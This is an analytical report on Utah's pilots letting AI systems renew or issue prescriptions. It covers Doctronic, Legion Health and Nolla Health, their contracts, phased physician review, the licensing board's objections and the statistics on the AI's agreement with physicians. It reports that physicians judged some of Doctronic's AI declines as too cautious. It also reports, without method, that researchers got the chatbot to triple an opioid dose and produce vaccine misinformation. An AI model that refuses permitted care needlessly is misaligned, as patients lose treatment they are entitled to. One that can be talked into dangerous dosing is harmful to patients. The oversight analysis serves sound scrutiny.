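The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which is the signed contract despite its title. The parties signed it on 23 and 24 October 2025. It was to last 12 months, until late October 2026, with one possible extension of up to 12 more. Deseret News reported that the service went live in December 2025.

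A patient creates a free account, proves their identity through an outside verification company and uploads a photograph of the pill bottle or an old label. The software checks that the name matches, reads the drug and dose, and searches Surescripts, a national database of pharmacy records, for a newer prescription. If it finds one with a different dose or schedule, a clinician takes over. Otherwise a chatbot asks what the drug is for and whether it still works. It also asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illness and any laboratory tests that were due. The AI then applies clinical guidelines and either sends a 30-, 60- or 90-day renewal to the pharmacy or refers the case to a physician. Dinsmore said the charge was $4 per renewal.

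The AI may not renew controlled substances, which include opioids and other drugs people may abuse. Patients can ask for a human physician at any point. Pharmacists can see that a renewal came from an AI and can refer it to a Doctronic physician. After a limited number of refills, the patient must see a clinician.

The contract's drug list has 192 entries, though press accounts put the number at 190 or 191. Many are mild drugs, such as vitamin D and allergy pills. The list also includes apixaban and rivaroxaban, which prevent blood clots but can cause dangerous bleeding. Other entries include flecainide for irregular heartbeats, the steroid prednisone and many antidepressants.

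Physician checks taper in three phases. For the first 250 patients, a physician reviews every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, physicians review every renewal after it goes to the pharmacy. After that, they review 5–10% of renewals each month and analyze escalated cases every quarter. Nolla's three stages follow the same pattern with smaller groups, but Nolla uses two physicians at the start.

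Other accounts of these phases differ from the contract. Dinsmore and IT Brief UK applied the threshold of 250 to each drug class, which would cover up to 2,250 renewals across the nine classes on the list. Fierce Healthcare described phase two as a 10% sample, but the contract requires physicians to review every renewal in that phase. The contract is the better evidence, though the office's director can amend the protocol in writing, so the rules may have changed since.

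Doctronic's best-known claim is that its AI agrees with physicians more than 99% of the time. In the study behind it, company scientists compared the AI with board-certified clinicians on 500 urgent-care telehealth visits. The treatment plans matched in 99.2% of cases, but the leading diagnoses matched in only 81%. The study did not test renewals of long-term prescriptions, but a state spokesperson told Axios that the AI's prescription recommendations had matched those of doctors in more than 99% of cases, which made the figure sound more relevant to the pilot than it was.

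### The licensing board's letter

On 20 April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) wrote to the state's AI office with a "strong recommendation" to suspend the program immediately, pending further discussion. Eleven of its 14 members signed. Axios' *Utah medical licensing board urges state to suspend AI prescriptions* (2026) described the signers as 11 doctors, but three are physician assistants. The Associated Press story *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026), published in The Philadelphia Inquirer, dated the letter to March. The reporter may have confused it with the board's March meeting, where Zach Boyd, the AI office's director, explained the pilot.

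The board argued that a clinician has to reassess the patient at each refill, adjusting doses, looking for side effects and new drug interactions, and making sure the drug still works. Otherwise, it warned, patients could stay on outdated or inferior treatment for months or years.

The medical board also objected to how the state had handled the pilot, writing that it learned of the agreement only when the system was already live. Alan Smith, the family physician who chairs the board, told the Associated Press that he and his colleagues found out from news reports. Speaking only for himself, he summarized the state's message as "Yes this is going on. And no, you don't have a say in it." In its proposal, which is part of the contract, Doctronic had presented the pilot as a chance for the board to learn from experience and promised to share performance results with it.

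Boyd and Mark Steinagel, who directs the state's Division of Professional Licensing, replied the next day in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026). They declined to suspend the pilot, saying it already met the standard of care because a licensed physician was still approving every renewal. They wrote that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and that it included many of the suggested safeguards. They also reminded the board that its role was advisory and that it should make such recommendations in public meetings.

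The two accounts of the consultation are compatible because Utah had consulted doctors but not the board. Boyd told The Salt Lake Tribune (2026) in January that the state had worked with independent doctors and pharmacists on the contract.

The state's reply on safety was a good reason not to stop the pilot in April, but it did not address what would happen once physicians stopped approving each renewal. In a letter to Smith's board on 25 June, the American College of Physicians (2026), which represents internal medicine doctors, opposed that move to autonomous renewals and argued that agreement between the AI and physicians doesn't by itself establish safety.

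The complaint about consultation led the state to involve the board more. Boyd and Steinagel offered the board a part in reviewing pilot data and future proposals. Boyd told Fierce Healthcare that his office had set up a joint working group with the board by August.

### Is a renewal a routine task?

The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest US doctors' organization, sided with the board, warning that "prescription renewals aren't routine checkboxes." Its chief executive, John Whyte, had said in January that AI without physician input posed "serious risks to patients and physicians alike", Deseret News reported. The Utah Academy of Family Physicians also had "significant concerns", according to Managed Healthcare Executive's *Doctronic's AI for prescription renewals gets OK from Utah, stirs some debate* (2026). Smith gave the most concrete reason, saying that when he sees patients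 after six months, he often finds that their medical history or situation has changed.

According to Medical Economics (2026), Doctronic replied that renewing a drug for a stable patient takes little clinical judgment and that delays do harm. In its proposal to the state, the company also said that clinicians often renew prescriptions without any contact with the patient, or by asking a standard set of questions.

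Boyd's office, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, developed this argument in its *Policy Memorandum* of 6 May 2026. It noted that in ordinary practice a covering clinician may approve refills from a queue with little review of the patient's recent tests. Utah already lets pharmacists give an emergency refill, typically 30 days' supply, without asking the prescriber. Requiring Doctronic to obtain a patient's full medical record would therefore hold it to a standard that several existing ways of getting a refill don't meet.

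The office also conceded that these comparisons had limits. A local pharmacist may know the patient, and an emergency doctor examines them, but Doctronic's chatbot does neither. The pilot is also mainly for long-term illness, where a patient's recent history matters most.

Both sides have a point, because they are comparing the AI with different things. The board described how a clinician ought to handle a refill, while Doctronic and the state described how busy clinics often do. A chatbot that asks every patient about side effects could well be safer than a doctor who approves a queue of requests in a few minutes. But it could be worse than a doctor who knows the patient and notices something the questions don't cover. Settling this would require comparing how many inappropriate renewals each method allows, and the state hasn't published that comparison.

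### Blood thinners and missing records

Smith's main example of a dangerous drug was blood thinners. A patient who has taken one safely for years may develop a stomach ulcer, and the drug can then cause serious internal bleeding. If the patient doesn't know about the ulcer or doesn't mention the symptoms, pharmacy records won't show it.

Boyd replied that Doctronic had so far been too cautious, often sending uncontroversial cases to doctors. In the May memorandum, his office proposed removing flecainide and similar heart-rhythm drugs from the drug list. It also proposed asking patients on apixaban, rivaroxaban or the anti-clotting drug clopidogrel about unusual bruising, blood in the urine, recent use of certain painkillers and planned procedures before every refill. Any "yes" would send the case to a physician. These patients would also need a physician visit at about 90 days and current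 laboratory results on file. By July, the Associated Press reported, several drugs had come off the list, including one for irregular heartbeats.

Critics also wanted Doctronic to obtain patients' electronic health records, which can contain test results and hospital notes that Surescripts lacks. The office considered requiring either the records or a free telehealth appointment, but preferred to have Doctronic recommend one or the other and let patients decline both if they gave a reason. The office argued that a strict requirement would shut out some of the people the pilot is meant to help, and cited an estimate that 22.1% of Utah adults have no primary care provider.

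Part of that reasoning is weak. The office argued that Doctronic's list already excludes the drugs for which a full record would matter most, including those that need routine lab monitoring. But the list includes metformin, a diabetes drug, and several statins, which lower cholesterol, and the same memorandum gives metformin and statins as examples of drugs for which recent test results help a prescriber. The new conditions for blood thinners address Smith's objection better than the claim that the list was already safe.

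### A license without an exam

Bressman's remark that something not human had in effect received a medical license was part of a longer argument. Bressman (2026), in *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah*, accepted that refilling stable medication is less risky than diagnosing disease, and did not oppose AI prescribing in principle. He objected that Utah let a company propose its own benchmarks, start the service and study its performance later, whereas doctors must train under supervision and pass standard tests before they may practice. He wanted common national standards, with tests for weaknesses particular to AI, such as inventing facts or agreeing too readily with the user. He told the Associated Press that Utah should have demanded data on refills before the launch.

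Managed Healthcare Executive reported in March that Robert Steinbrook of Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, objected to the same shift toward autonomous medical practice. On 13 May, Public Citizen (2026) wrote to Boyd to support the board's call for a suspension. *Artificial Intelligence and Drug Prescribing* (2026), in the group's newsletter Worst Pills, Best Pills, highlighted that Doctronic calls itself "the world's #1 AI doctor".

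Utah answers the licensing objection by saying that each prescription is issued under a human physician's license. But under Doctronic's contract, the licensing division agrees not to take action against a physician for serving only as the named prescriber and never interacting with the patient. Once prior review ends, the physician named on a renewal may have had no part in the decision.

The state's reply on evidence is stronger. In phase one, the AI makes recommendations and a licensed physician decides, which resembles supervised training. Boyd and Steinagel wrote that the company must show consistent safety before moving to the next phase, and that they can cancel the pilot. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a JAMA Health Forum commentary, considered the safeguards meaningful and called the pilot a "measured step".

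Even so, Doctronic's contract lists what the company must measure, such as how often the AI agrees with physicians, but sets no passing score. Bressman's criticism holds here because a regulator who decides what counts as good enough after seeing the results has a lot of room to be lenient.

### Access and cost

The argument for the pilot is that patients are harmed when they run out of medicine. Doctronic told the state that all but five of Utah's counties have a shortage of primary care doctors in at least some areas. Boyd's office cited estimates that not taking medication as prescribed is associated with about 125,000 US deaths a year and $100–300 billion in avoidable health spending. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that about 30% of the problem comes from difficulty getting a prescription.

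These figures describe the national problem, and the pilot can address only part of it. Pavelle's 30% includes patients who can't afford the drug, and a cheap renewal doesn't lower the price at the pharmacy. A renewal service also can't help someone who has never obtained a prescription. It is most useful to people whose refills have run out and who would otherwise wait weeks for an appointment. The pilot could do real good for that group, but the state does not yet know how much.

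Doctronic's founders told Fortune (2026) in January that tens of thousands of Utah patients could use the system in its first year. In August the system was still in phase one, which the contract limits to 250 patients. The founders also hoped to move on to new prescriptions in low-risk cases, such as antibiotics, but Nolla reached that stage first, with acne.

Some supporters attributed the opposition to self-interest. Adam Meier of the Cicero Institute, a think tank that promotes state licensing of medical AI, told the Associated Press that doctors and other health workers feared for their jobs. Such fears may explain some of the resistance, but they don't rebut the specific claim about bleeding ulcers, which Utah's own office took seriously enough to propose new rules. The board had made its own accusation of self-interest, writing that financial motives had overridden patient safety.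 Boyd and Steinagel denied that the state had any interest in the company's finances.

### Legion Health's narrower pilot

Legion Health is a virtual psychiatric clinic that has treated nearly 10,000 patients in Texas. Utah signed an agreement with it in mid-March 2026, according to TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot*. The AI may renew certain non-controlled psychiatric drugs, such as common treatments for depression and anxiety.

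Legion's pilot differs from Doctronic's mainly in who may take part. Legion's patients must be stable, have a treatment plan with a licensed psychiatrist, and not have been in a psychiatric hospital in the past year, PYMNTS reported. They must also opt in after learning they are dealing with AI. A clinician checks each of the first 250 requests before the renewal goes through.

These limits address part of the licensing board's objection, because a psychiatrist already knows the patient. They also weaken the argument that the pilot expands access to care. The Utah Department of Commerce justified the pilot partly by noting that up to 500,000 residents lack adequate behavioral health care, but people without a psychiatrist don't qualify, and the benefit for those who do qualify is a faster refill.

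Health Tech World's *Startup cleared to use AI for prescribing psychiatric meds* reported that Brent Kious, a psychiatrist at the University of Utah, still wanted more openness and "more rigorous testing" before patients had to trust the system. Legion replied that it would send monthly reports to regulators and work closely with pharmacists. The pilot had not begun by 2 December 2026, so it had produced no results. On that date, *Legion Health raises $17M to let AI renew psychiatric prescriptions in Utah* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company planned to launch it by the end of the year.

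| | Doctronic | Legion Health | Nolla Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the AI decides | Whether to continue the same drug and dose | Whether to continue the same drug and dose | Whether the patient has treatable acne, and which drug to start |
| Drugs | About 190 at launch, including blood thinners | Non-controlled psychiatric drugs | Eight topical acne treatments |
| Existing clinician's decision to rely on | Yes | Yes, from a psychiatrist | No |
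| Prior review | First 250 patients | First 250 requests | First 100 patients, by two physicians |
| Last reported status | Phase one, August 2026 | Not launched, 2 December 2026 | Stage one, early October 2026 |

### What Utah has published about Doctronic

After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reported on its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page that it had received no reports of serious safety incidents from the company or the public. Doctronic had rated the cases in which its AI and the physicians disagreed, and put none above "minor-to-moderate risk". The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits because it had scheduled most measurements of them for later phases.

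In May, the state published results from the first five months, which Fierce Healthcare summarized. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. For the rest of those recommendations, the physician wanted more information and a second physician reviewed the case. In 97% of cases, at least one of the two thought renewal was appropriate. The AI declined to renew in the other 28%. Physicians agreed with 69% of those decisions and called the other 31% too cautious.

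If the 69% applies to every case the AI declined, first reviewers agreed with the AI about 85% of the time overall (0.72 × 0.91 + 0.28 × 0.69). That is well below the 99% figure from the launch, though in most of the disagreements over declined cases, reviewers thought the AI had been too cautious. The sample was small and the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, but the state has since started an independent review.

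Utah welcomed the excess caution in its data sheet, TechTarget reported, while Adam Oskowitz, Doctronic's other co-founder, said the company could "tune the system" to approve more requests. That would spare some patients a needless referral, but physicians would then have assessed a more cautious system than the one that would later run with less supervision.

The figures don't cover deliberate misuse. Soon after the launch, security researchers got Doctronic's chatbot to triple an opioid dose and produce vaccine misinformation, according to PYMNTS. The state acknowledged that an outside test had found weaknesses under hostile use, but said firm blocks prevent the pilot from dispensing controlled substances. The blocks matter more than the chatbot's replies, because a patient who talks the chatbot into recommending an opioid still can't get one through the pilot.

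### Which objections carry over to Nolla

The argument about clinical judgment applies most strongly to Nolla, which can't rely on a clinician having already examined the patient and chosen the drug. In Doctronic's study, the AI and the clinicians agreed on treatment far more often than on the leading diagnosis, which gives a rough idea of how much harder diagnosis is. Those figures don't apply to Nolla, because the software and the conditions were different, but an AI that has to diagnose as well as prescribe can make mistakes at either step.

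Smith's warning about dangerous drugs mostly doesn't apply to Nolla's pilot. Topical acne treatments can irritate the skin, but their risks are far smaller than the bleeding risk of apixaban. Laboratory results and hospital notes also matter less for a cream than for a heart drug, and people have little reason to trick the app because acne creams aren't drugs of abuse. The more serious danger with Nolla is a missed diagnosis, which could leave another skin disease untreated while the patient waits for the cream to work.

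Bressman's point about licensing applies fully once Nolla's pilot reaches its second stage. His demand for standards before deployment also applies, though Nolla's published target of 95% agreement is more specific than anything in Doctronic's contract. The board's complaint about being left out is much weaker here, because its members helped with Nolla's pilot.

The argument about access is also different for acne. Untreated acne doesn't cause the deaths that Doctronic and Utah cited to defend renewals, so urgency is a weaker reason to take a risk. But an app that can write a first prescription can reach people who have no doctor and no prescription to renew, which neither earlier pilot could do.

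## What did supporters and critics say about the Nolla pilot?

Nolla's executives and the head of Utah's AI office defended the pilot as a controlled way to get care to more people. The best-known critic is John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association (AMA), who reportedly thinks such tools should not practice medicine autonomously. The company and the state both say that Utah's medical licensing board, or some of its members, took part in the preparations, but neither claims that the board endorsed the result.

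### Access, waiting times and price

Luis Wenus, Nolla's co-founder and chief executive, argued that the app improves access to care. He said in remarks published in ASCO AI in Oncology that it can get someone personalized treatment "in minutes instead of long waits or going without care altogether". According to the same article, about one in three Americans lives in a "health-care desert", an area with too little medical care.

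An app can reach people who live far from a clinic, as can ordinary telehealth, including Nolla's own earlier service. Letting the AI prescribe improves access only if it makes remote care faster or cheaper, and it can't save patients much time until prior review ends.

According to the Ground News summary that Responsibility2nd reposted, Wenus wants to make skin care more affordable, and a typical visit costs $150 to $300. Many insured patients pay less than the full price. The app costs $4.99 a month, or about $60 a year, which is roughly what Nolla Health had been charging for a single month of its earlier acne service. A company with fresh capital can afford to lose money on a few hundred patients, so the pilot price is weak evidence of what the service would cost later.

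Wenus has an obvious commercial interest, because a successful year in Utah would help Nolla persuade investors and other states.

Zach Boyd, the director of Utah's AI office, who is on leave from a professorship at Brigham Young University (Managed Healthcare Executive, 2026), made a similar argument about access. "People are dissatisfied with the healthcare system, and we have a shortage of workers," he told KSL, adding that waits were long and prices high. Boyd has no commercial motive, but his office negotiates and monitors the sandbox agreements, so it has an institutional interest in showing that the sandbox works.

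Neither man said in these remarks how long acne patients in Utah wait for an appointment or how many give up. Those figures would show how much the pilot could help. A national shortage of clinicians doesn't show that adults with mild acne are going untreated, especially since some acne products can be bought without a prescription.

### Is the AI under control?

"People are right to worry about AI in medicine that nobody can control," Zaid Fadul, Nolla's chief medical advisor, said in ASCO AI in Oncology, but he described the program as the opposite. The company mainly argues that the software can't improvise a treatment. Wenus also said the side effects of the eight permitted drugs are limited to local irritation or dryness, TechSpot reported.

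TechSpot called the pilot's narrow scope "the good news". Its article also described two AI failures of the kind that worry the public. A 60-year-old man replaced the salt in his diet with sodium bromide on ChatGPT's advice and developed bromism, a form of poisoning that can cause psychiatric symptoms. Google withdrew some AI-written search answers after a report found inaccurate health information in them. Both cases involved systems that can give almost any advice. If Nolla's software works as described, it can't recommend anything outside its list, so that kind of failure is very unlikely.

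The list doesn't protect patients from a wrong diagnosis, though, so it matters who the reviewing physicians are. Fadul, who has assured the public that the AI is under control, advises Nolla and belongs to the team that oversees the pilot. The two physicians who review each case in stage one work independently of each other, but not necessarily of Nolla.

The agreement with the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy also makes Nolla "fully responsible" for monitoring the permitted activities and requires it to have an effective plan to find and reduce risks. This is normal, since clinics also monitor their own care. Fadul's position makes his assurance a less convincing check than the state's outside evaluators, though it doesn't show that he would overlook a mistake.

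### Confirming a result or looking for one

Fadul and Boyd described the purpose of the pilot differently, and Fadul sounded more confident about the outcome. He told KSL that the first hundred patients were "really critically important", but that the company had already tested the system on more than 10,000 cases. "This is just a chance to do it live," he said. Boyd said the state lets a company operate outside the normal rules "for a little while" so that officials can assess whether the model could be beneficial.

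Boyd sounded more confident in ASCO AI in Oncology, where he called the pilot "a significant step forward" in using AI to improve access and said it maintained "rigorous oversight and safety". That is strong praise for a pilot with no published patient results. The quotation probably comes from Nolla's press release, because Wenus's words in the same article do. Readers might well take it as the endorsement that the contract disclaims.

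He described the monitoring more modestly, telling KSL that companies "just submit to us things like the number of patients that they've served", along with any outcomes they have observed. If Nolla moved as fast as its schedule allows, the state might have only one of these monthly reports, along with the AI's agreement rate and any record of serious adverse events, when it decided whether to end prior review. The state could learn in those four weeks whether physicians accept the AI's choices, but it would learn little about whether the treatments worked, since many topical acne drugs take two or three months to show their full effect.

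Fadul also hopes to extend the service to patients "from 13 and up", as long as "the data proves out like I think it will". The expansion makes commercial sense because acne is most common in the teenage years. But the pilot admits only adults, so its data won't cover minors. Good results in adults would support a trial in teenagers, who have the same disease and often use the same creams. They would still leave open questions specific to minors, such as how a parent gives consent, who may see a child's facial photographs, and whether a 13-year-old would report a bad reaction at a weekly check-in.

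### The AMA's objection

Whyte "argues these tools shouldn't autonomously practice medicine", according to one clause in the Ground News summary on Free Republic. Ground News, which summarizes other outlets' stories, paraphrases Whyte without naming the story his view came from, so it's unclear whether he was commenting on Nolla or on AI prescribing in general.

The paraphrase is believable because it matches what Whyte and the AMA had said before. In January, he argued for physician oversight of Doctronic's renewals, telling Fortune that medicine is about "judgment, context, and accountability" and not just arriving at an answer. The AMA's *Who can be licensed as a physician?* says that new AMA policy bars AI from being licensed as a physician. The AMA's *Artificial intelligence can augment physicians but don’t call it doctor* also distinguishes supporting care from practicing medicine.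 Both pages were online by August, before Nolla's announcement.

On 16 October, eleven days after that announcement, *American Medical Association rolls out governance framework for agentic AI solutions* (Gleeson, 2026) reported another step. Agentic AI systems carry out tasks with little supervision, which fairly describes Nolla's software from stage two. The framework probably wasn't a reaction to Nolla, because such a framework takes longer than eleven days to write.

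Stage one seems compatible with the AMA's position, because the AI recommends and physicians decide. The pilot conflicts with that position once the AI issues prescriptions itself. Of Whyte's three concerns, accountability is the hardest for Nolla to answer. Choosing among eight creams for mild acne takes limited judgment, and a questionnaire can supply much of the context. But if the app mistakes another disease for acne in stage three, the physician whose license covers the prescription may never have seen the case.

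The AMA also has an interest, because it represents doctors, who could lose work and income to services like Nolla's. But the question of accountability is still reasonable.

### Dermatologists, pharmacists and patients

The October stories mostly quoted the same few people. KSL quoted only Fadul and Boyd. ASCO AI in Oncology added Wenus and Sara Gerke, a University of Illinois law professor who asked whether federal law requires the app to be cleared as a medical device. TechSpot relied on Wenus and earlier reporting. None of the three quoted a patient, a pharmacist or a dermatologist without ties to the company. Professional groups may have commented elsewhere, and their absence from these stories doesn't mean they approve.

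The gap matters most for dermatologists, who know how often rosacea or an infection of the hair follicles can pass for acne in a phone photograph, and how much harm a few months of the wrong cream would do. Outside dermatologists reviewed the program's design, but ASCO AI in Oncology doesn't name them or report their opinions, and taking part in the review doesn't mean they supported the pilot.

The following reactions concern Doctronic's prescription-renewal pilot, not Nolla's pilot. Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) reported in March that the Utah Academy of Family Physicians had accused the state of moving ahead "without the necessary guardrails". Fadul is a fellow of that group's national parent organization, so family doctors evidently disagree about AI prescribing. Public Citizen argued that software should not refill prescriptions autonomously at all, a principle that would also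 rule out Nolla's later stages. N. Lance Downing, a physician at Stanford Medicine, saw the renewal pilot as neither a major concern nor a major technological achievement.

All of them were discussing Doctronic's renewals, which involve riskier drugs but no new diagnosis. Their statements therefore help explain the arguments but don't establish their positions on Nolla.

### What the licensing board did

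According to ASCO AI in Oncology, Nolla says it worked with the "Utah Medical Board" before the launch. Boyd made a narrower claim to KSL, saying that members of the medical licensing board were included in developing the pilot. Nolla's wording suggests that the board acted as a body, while Boyd's would be true if a few members had joined some meetings. His version also fits better with the joint working group that his office had set up with the board by August.

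The contract gives the medical board no formal role in authorizing the pilot. The AI office grants the legal relief "in consultation with the Division", meaning the Division of Professional Licensing. The board advises the Division, and the two are easy to confuse. A headline could correctly say that Utah's licensing agency agreed to the pilot, but the evidence doesn't show that the medical board approved it.

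The statements by Nolla and Boyd support only the conclusion that board members advised on the pilot. The board had asked the state in April to suspend Doctronic's pilot, so Nolla would have had good reason to advertise an endorsement, but Nolla claimed only cooperation. There is also no evidence that the board objected to Nolla. The Next Web's *Utah let an AI renew prescriptions without a doctor* has a longer headline that says the medical board "wants it stopped", but this refers to Doctronic's pilot.

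The board's advice doesn't mean that it agreed with the pilot. In April the board had argued that even a refill needs a clinician's reassessment. Taken literally, that principle would also rule out a first prescription that no clinician checks in advance. The members may have decided that acne creams are safe enough for an exception, or they may have tried to improve a plan that they expected the state to adopt anyway. Minutes of a vote, or a letter like the one in April, would show whether the board agreed.

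Utah also has a Clinical AI Advisory Network, which is separate from the licensing board, so support from its members would not amount to support from the board. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Clinical AI Advisory Network* lists members including hospital doctors, university researchers, a health care lawyer and Jennifer Dailey-Provost, a Democratic leader in the Utah House.

### The debate in November

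In the summary of HealthDay's 4 November article, Vohnoutka, a registered nurse who writes for the service, described Utah's decision as "sparking debate over safety and oversight". The summary names no one on either side. The phrase fairly describes the wider argument over AI prescribing in Utah, which had been running since January. In October, Vaidya had also called the state's health AI program "controversial" and written that Utah was "doubling down" on it. But the detailed public objections were mostly about Doctronic.

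The most important development for Nolla that month was a draft state law on clinical AI. Boyd's office prepared the draft with Representative Dave Shallenberger and posted it on 24 November, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026). The draft was for the 2027 legislative session and had no bill number yet. The office asked for comments and called the text "not set in stone".

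The draft defines "meaningful review" of an AI's output. A licensed provider has to evaluate "the specific output for the specific individual" before it reaches the patient, and must be able to change or reject it. Review doesn't count if the provider checks only a sample, checks after the output has reached the patient, or has too many cases, too little time or too little information.

Nolla's stage one would probably meet this definition, provided that the photographs and questionnaire give the two physicians enough information to judge each case. Stages two and three would fail because physicians check prescriptions only after the AI has issued them, and in stage three they routinely check only a sample. Most of what Nolla calls "physician oversight" would therefore not count as meaningful review under the definition proposed by the office that authorized the pilot.

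The office's position is consistent, because under the draft, systems that act without such review could still operate in Utah, but only under a sandbox agreement like Nolla's. In effect, the office accepts the critics' point that a later check is no substitute for an earlier one, but rejects the conclusion that the state should forbid the experiment. If the text became law unchanged, Nolla would need another agreement to continue in the same way after its year ran out. Otherwise, physicians would have to go back to approving each prescription first.

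Brian Anderson, who heads the Coalition for Health AI, argued that a lack of proof that the tools work is a bigger obstacle for the industry than policy. He made the argument in an interview with Hughes (2026), *CHAI’s CEO on how state AI sandboxes could fill the evidence gap*, published on 2 December. Anderson isn't a complete outsider, since his coalition's director of strategy and policy, Lucy Orr Ewing, belongs to Utah's advisory network. His point is a problem for Nolla's supporters as much as for its critics, because the better access Wenus promises is worth little unless the treatment patients get in minutes is also the right one.

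## How much do the published safety figures show?

The published figures suggest that clinicians usually accept the software's recommendations, but they don't establish that its diagnoses are right or that patients' skin improves. Nolla has made two claims about tests before the pilot, and none of the October coverage gives a study design for either. The pilot's targets are more specific, but the decision to end prior review depends on only 100 patients, so a system that falls short of the target could still pass by luck.

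### The 96% and the 10,000 cases

Nolla says that licensed clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the system's treatment recommendations in "real-world cases", ASCO AI in Oncology reported. Fadul told KSL that the company had tested more than 10,000 cases before the launch. It's unclear whether these are the same cases. If they are, the margin of error is only about 0.4 percentage points, so luck can't explain the result. But clinicians would then have disagreed with up to 400 recommendations, and the coverage doesn't explain why. Their reasons could range from preferring a gentler cream to finding that the patient didn't have acne, which would be a much more serious error.

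The cases may have come from Nolla's own patients. At its US launch, Nolla Health (2025) said it had treated more than 50,000 patients abroad, and clinicians oversaw its American acne app. A service like that routinely produces AI recommendations paired with clinicians' decisions. If the 96% figure comes from that service, the clinicians probably saw the AI's suggestion before they decided.

That would matter because a suggestion can change a clinician's opinion. Sayres and colleagues, quoted in Managed Healthcare Executive (2026), wrote that AI assistance has been associated with more agreement between dermatologists and nonspecialists. This is good for patients when the AI is right, but it also means a high acceptance rate may partly reflect the AI's influence on the people checking it.

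Researchers can separate the two. In *Development and Assessment of an Artificial Intelligence–Based Tool for Skin Condition Diagnosis*, 20 primary care physicians and 20 nurse practitioners reviewed skin cases in early 2020. The researchers randomly assigned whether a clinician saw a given case with or without the AI's help, then compared the answers with diagnoses from a panel of three dermatologists. Nolla could run a simpler version by asking physicians to write their own prescription before they see the software's.

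A blind test would probably give a lower figure even for a good system, since two competent dermatologists may choose different creams for the same face. Acceptance is therefore a fair measure of whether a prescription was reasonable, but it is poorly suited to testing whether the AI can recognize the few patients who shouldn't be on the automated path. Suppose 3 in every 100 users have rosacea, a long-term condition that causes redness and bumps on the face. Software that treated everyone as an acne patient, but otherwise chose well, would get 97% agreement while misdiagnosing every rosacea patient.

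An average can also hide lower accuracy for one group of patients. If the AI were right for 98% of lighter-skinned users but only 78% of darker-skinned users, and darker-skinned users made up a tenth of the total, the overall figure would still be 96%. Such a gap is realistic because redness is harder to see on dark skin. None of the October reports breaks down the 96% by skin tone or acne severity. They also don't say whether the clinicians were dermatologists or whether they worked for Nolla.

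Nolla has registered a study that might eventually answer some of these questions. *Evaluation of One-Shot Vision Differential Diagnosis (OSVDE) and Multi-Step Conversational Non-Inferiority (MSCNE)* was recruiting 30 clinicians in April 2026 to complete diagnostic sessions remotely. A non-inferiority study tests whether one method is at most a set margin worse than another. The eligible specialties include dermatology, orthopedics and psychiatry, which suggests that the study tests general medical interviewing rather than acne prescribing. The registry summary contains no results and doesn't link the study to the 96% figure.

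Outside auditors could provide better evidence, but the contract with the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy lets them see individual records only with identifying details removed. Federal health privacy rules count full-face photographs as identifying. If Utah applies the same standard, auditors may have to judge the diagnoses from cropped images or without images.

### What the first 100 patients can establish

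To leave stage one, the AI must reach 95% agreement with physicians and cause no serious adverse events. The calculations below assume one prescription per patient and treat patients as independent. A system's true agreement rate is the rate it would have over very many patients. In a group of 100, the observed rate can easily be several points higher or lower.

| True agreement rate | Chance of at least 95 agreements in 100 |
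|---|---|
| 90% | 6% |
| 92% | 18% |
| 95% | 62% |
| 96% | 79% |
| 98% | 98% |

A system that physicians would reject one time in ten still has about a 6% chance of reaching the 95% target in the first 100 patients. If Nolla's 96% is accurate and carries over to Utah, the company has about a one in five chance of missing that target. Stage two is a much better test of agreement because it is larger. Over 500 patients, the 90% system would reach 95% less than one time in a thousand, but the AI would already have issued those prescriptions by then.

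The result also depends on how Nolla counts agreement when two physicians review the same case, which the published targets don't specify. For example, in Doctronic's results, the AI's recommendations to renew would miss a 95% target if only the first physician's verdict counted (91%), but meet it if approval by either of two physicians was enough (97%).

Physicians in stage one must see each prescription before approving it. Unless they record their own choice before seeing it, the 95% target has the same weakness as the 96% claim.

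The target for serious adverse events is even easier to meet. If a harm affects 1% of patients, there is a 37% chance that none of the first 100 will suffer it. Statisticians usually rule out a rate if it would give less than a 5% chance of seeing no events. By that standard, no events in 100 patients rules out rates above about 3%, and no events in 500 rules out rates above about 0.6%. A rate of 0.6% would mean 60 serious events among 10,000 patients.

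The real rate of serious reactions to acne creams is probably far below either limit, which makes the target less useful. If one patient in 1,000 had a serious reaction, Nolla would have a 90% chance of seeing none in stage one, however well or badly its software worked. Time is also short, so a patient who joins in the fourth week may have used the cream for only a few days when the state decides whether to end prior review.

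The safety figures also depend on how the pilot defines "serious." In drug trials, the word usually covers death, hospitalization, lasting disability, birth defects and similar harms. Using acne cream on rosacea for three months wouldn't count under that definition, though a wrong diagnosis is much more likely to lead to that than to a hospital stay.

### What a 10% sample would miss

In stage three, physicians check a tenth of each month's prescriptions. If the AI issued 1,000 in a month and ten were faulty, a random sample of 100 would include one of the ten on average, but about 35% of the time it would include none. If the reviewing physician recognized only 80% of the faulty prescriptions in the sample, the chance of finding none would rise to about 43%.

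Sampling checks the software better than it protects patients. If ten in every 1,000 prescriptions were faulty every month, the chance of missing all of them for three months in a row would be only about 4%, so Nolla and the state would probably learn that something was wrong. But about nine in ten of the faulty prescriptions would still have had no routine review.

The company also requires a physician to review every case with an escalation or a side effect. This rule is meant to fill the gap, but it works only when someone notices a problem. If four of the ten patients report one, a physician will review those four, but there is still about a 53% chance that the sample will include none of the other six.

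The safety of stage three depends heavily on what Nolla counts as a side effect, and the published stage rules give no threshold. Dryness and irritation are common with several acne creams. If every report of dry skin led to a review, physicians would see far more than 10% of cases, and stage three would be considerably safer than that figure suggests. But if the app treats mild irritation as a normal part of treatment, a symptom that might reveal a misdiagnosis could go unreviewed.

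### The eight drugs

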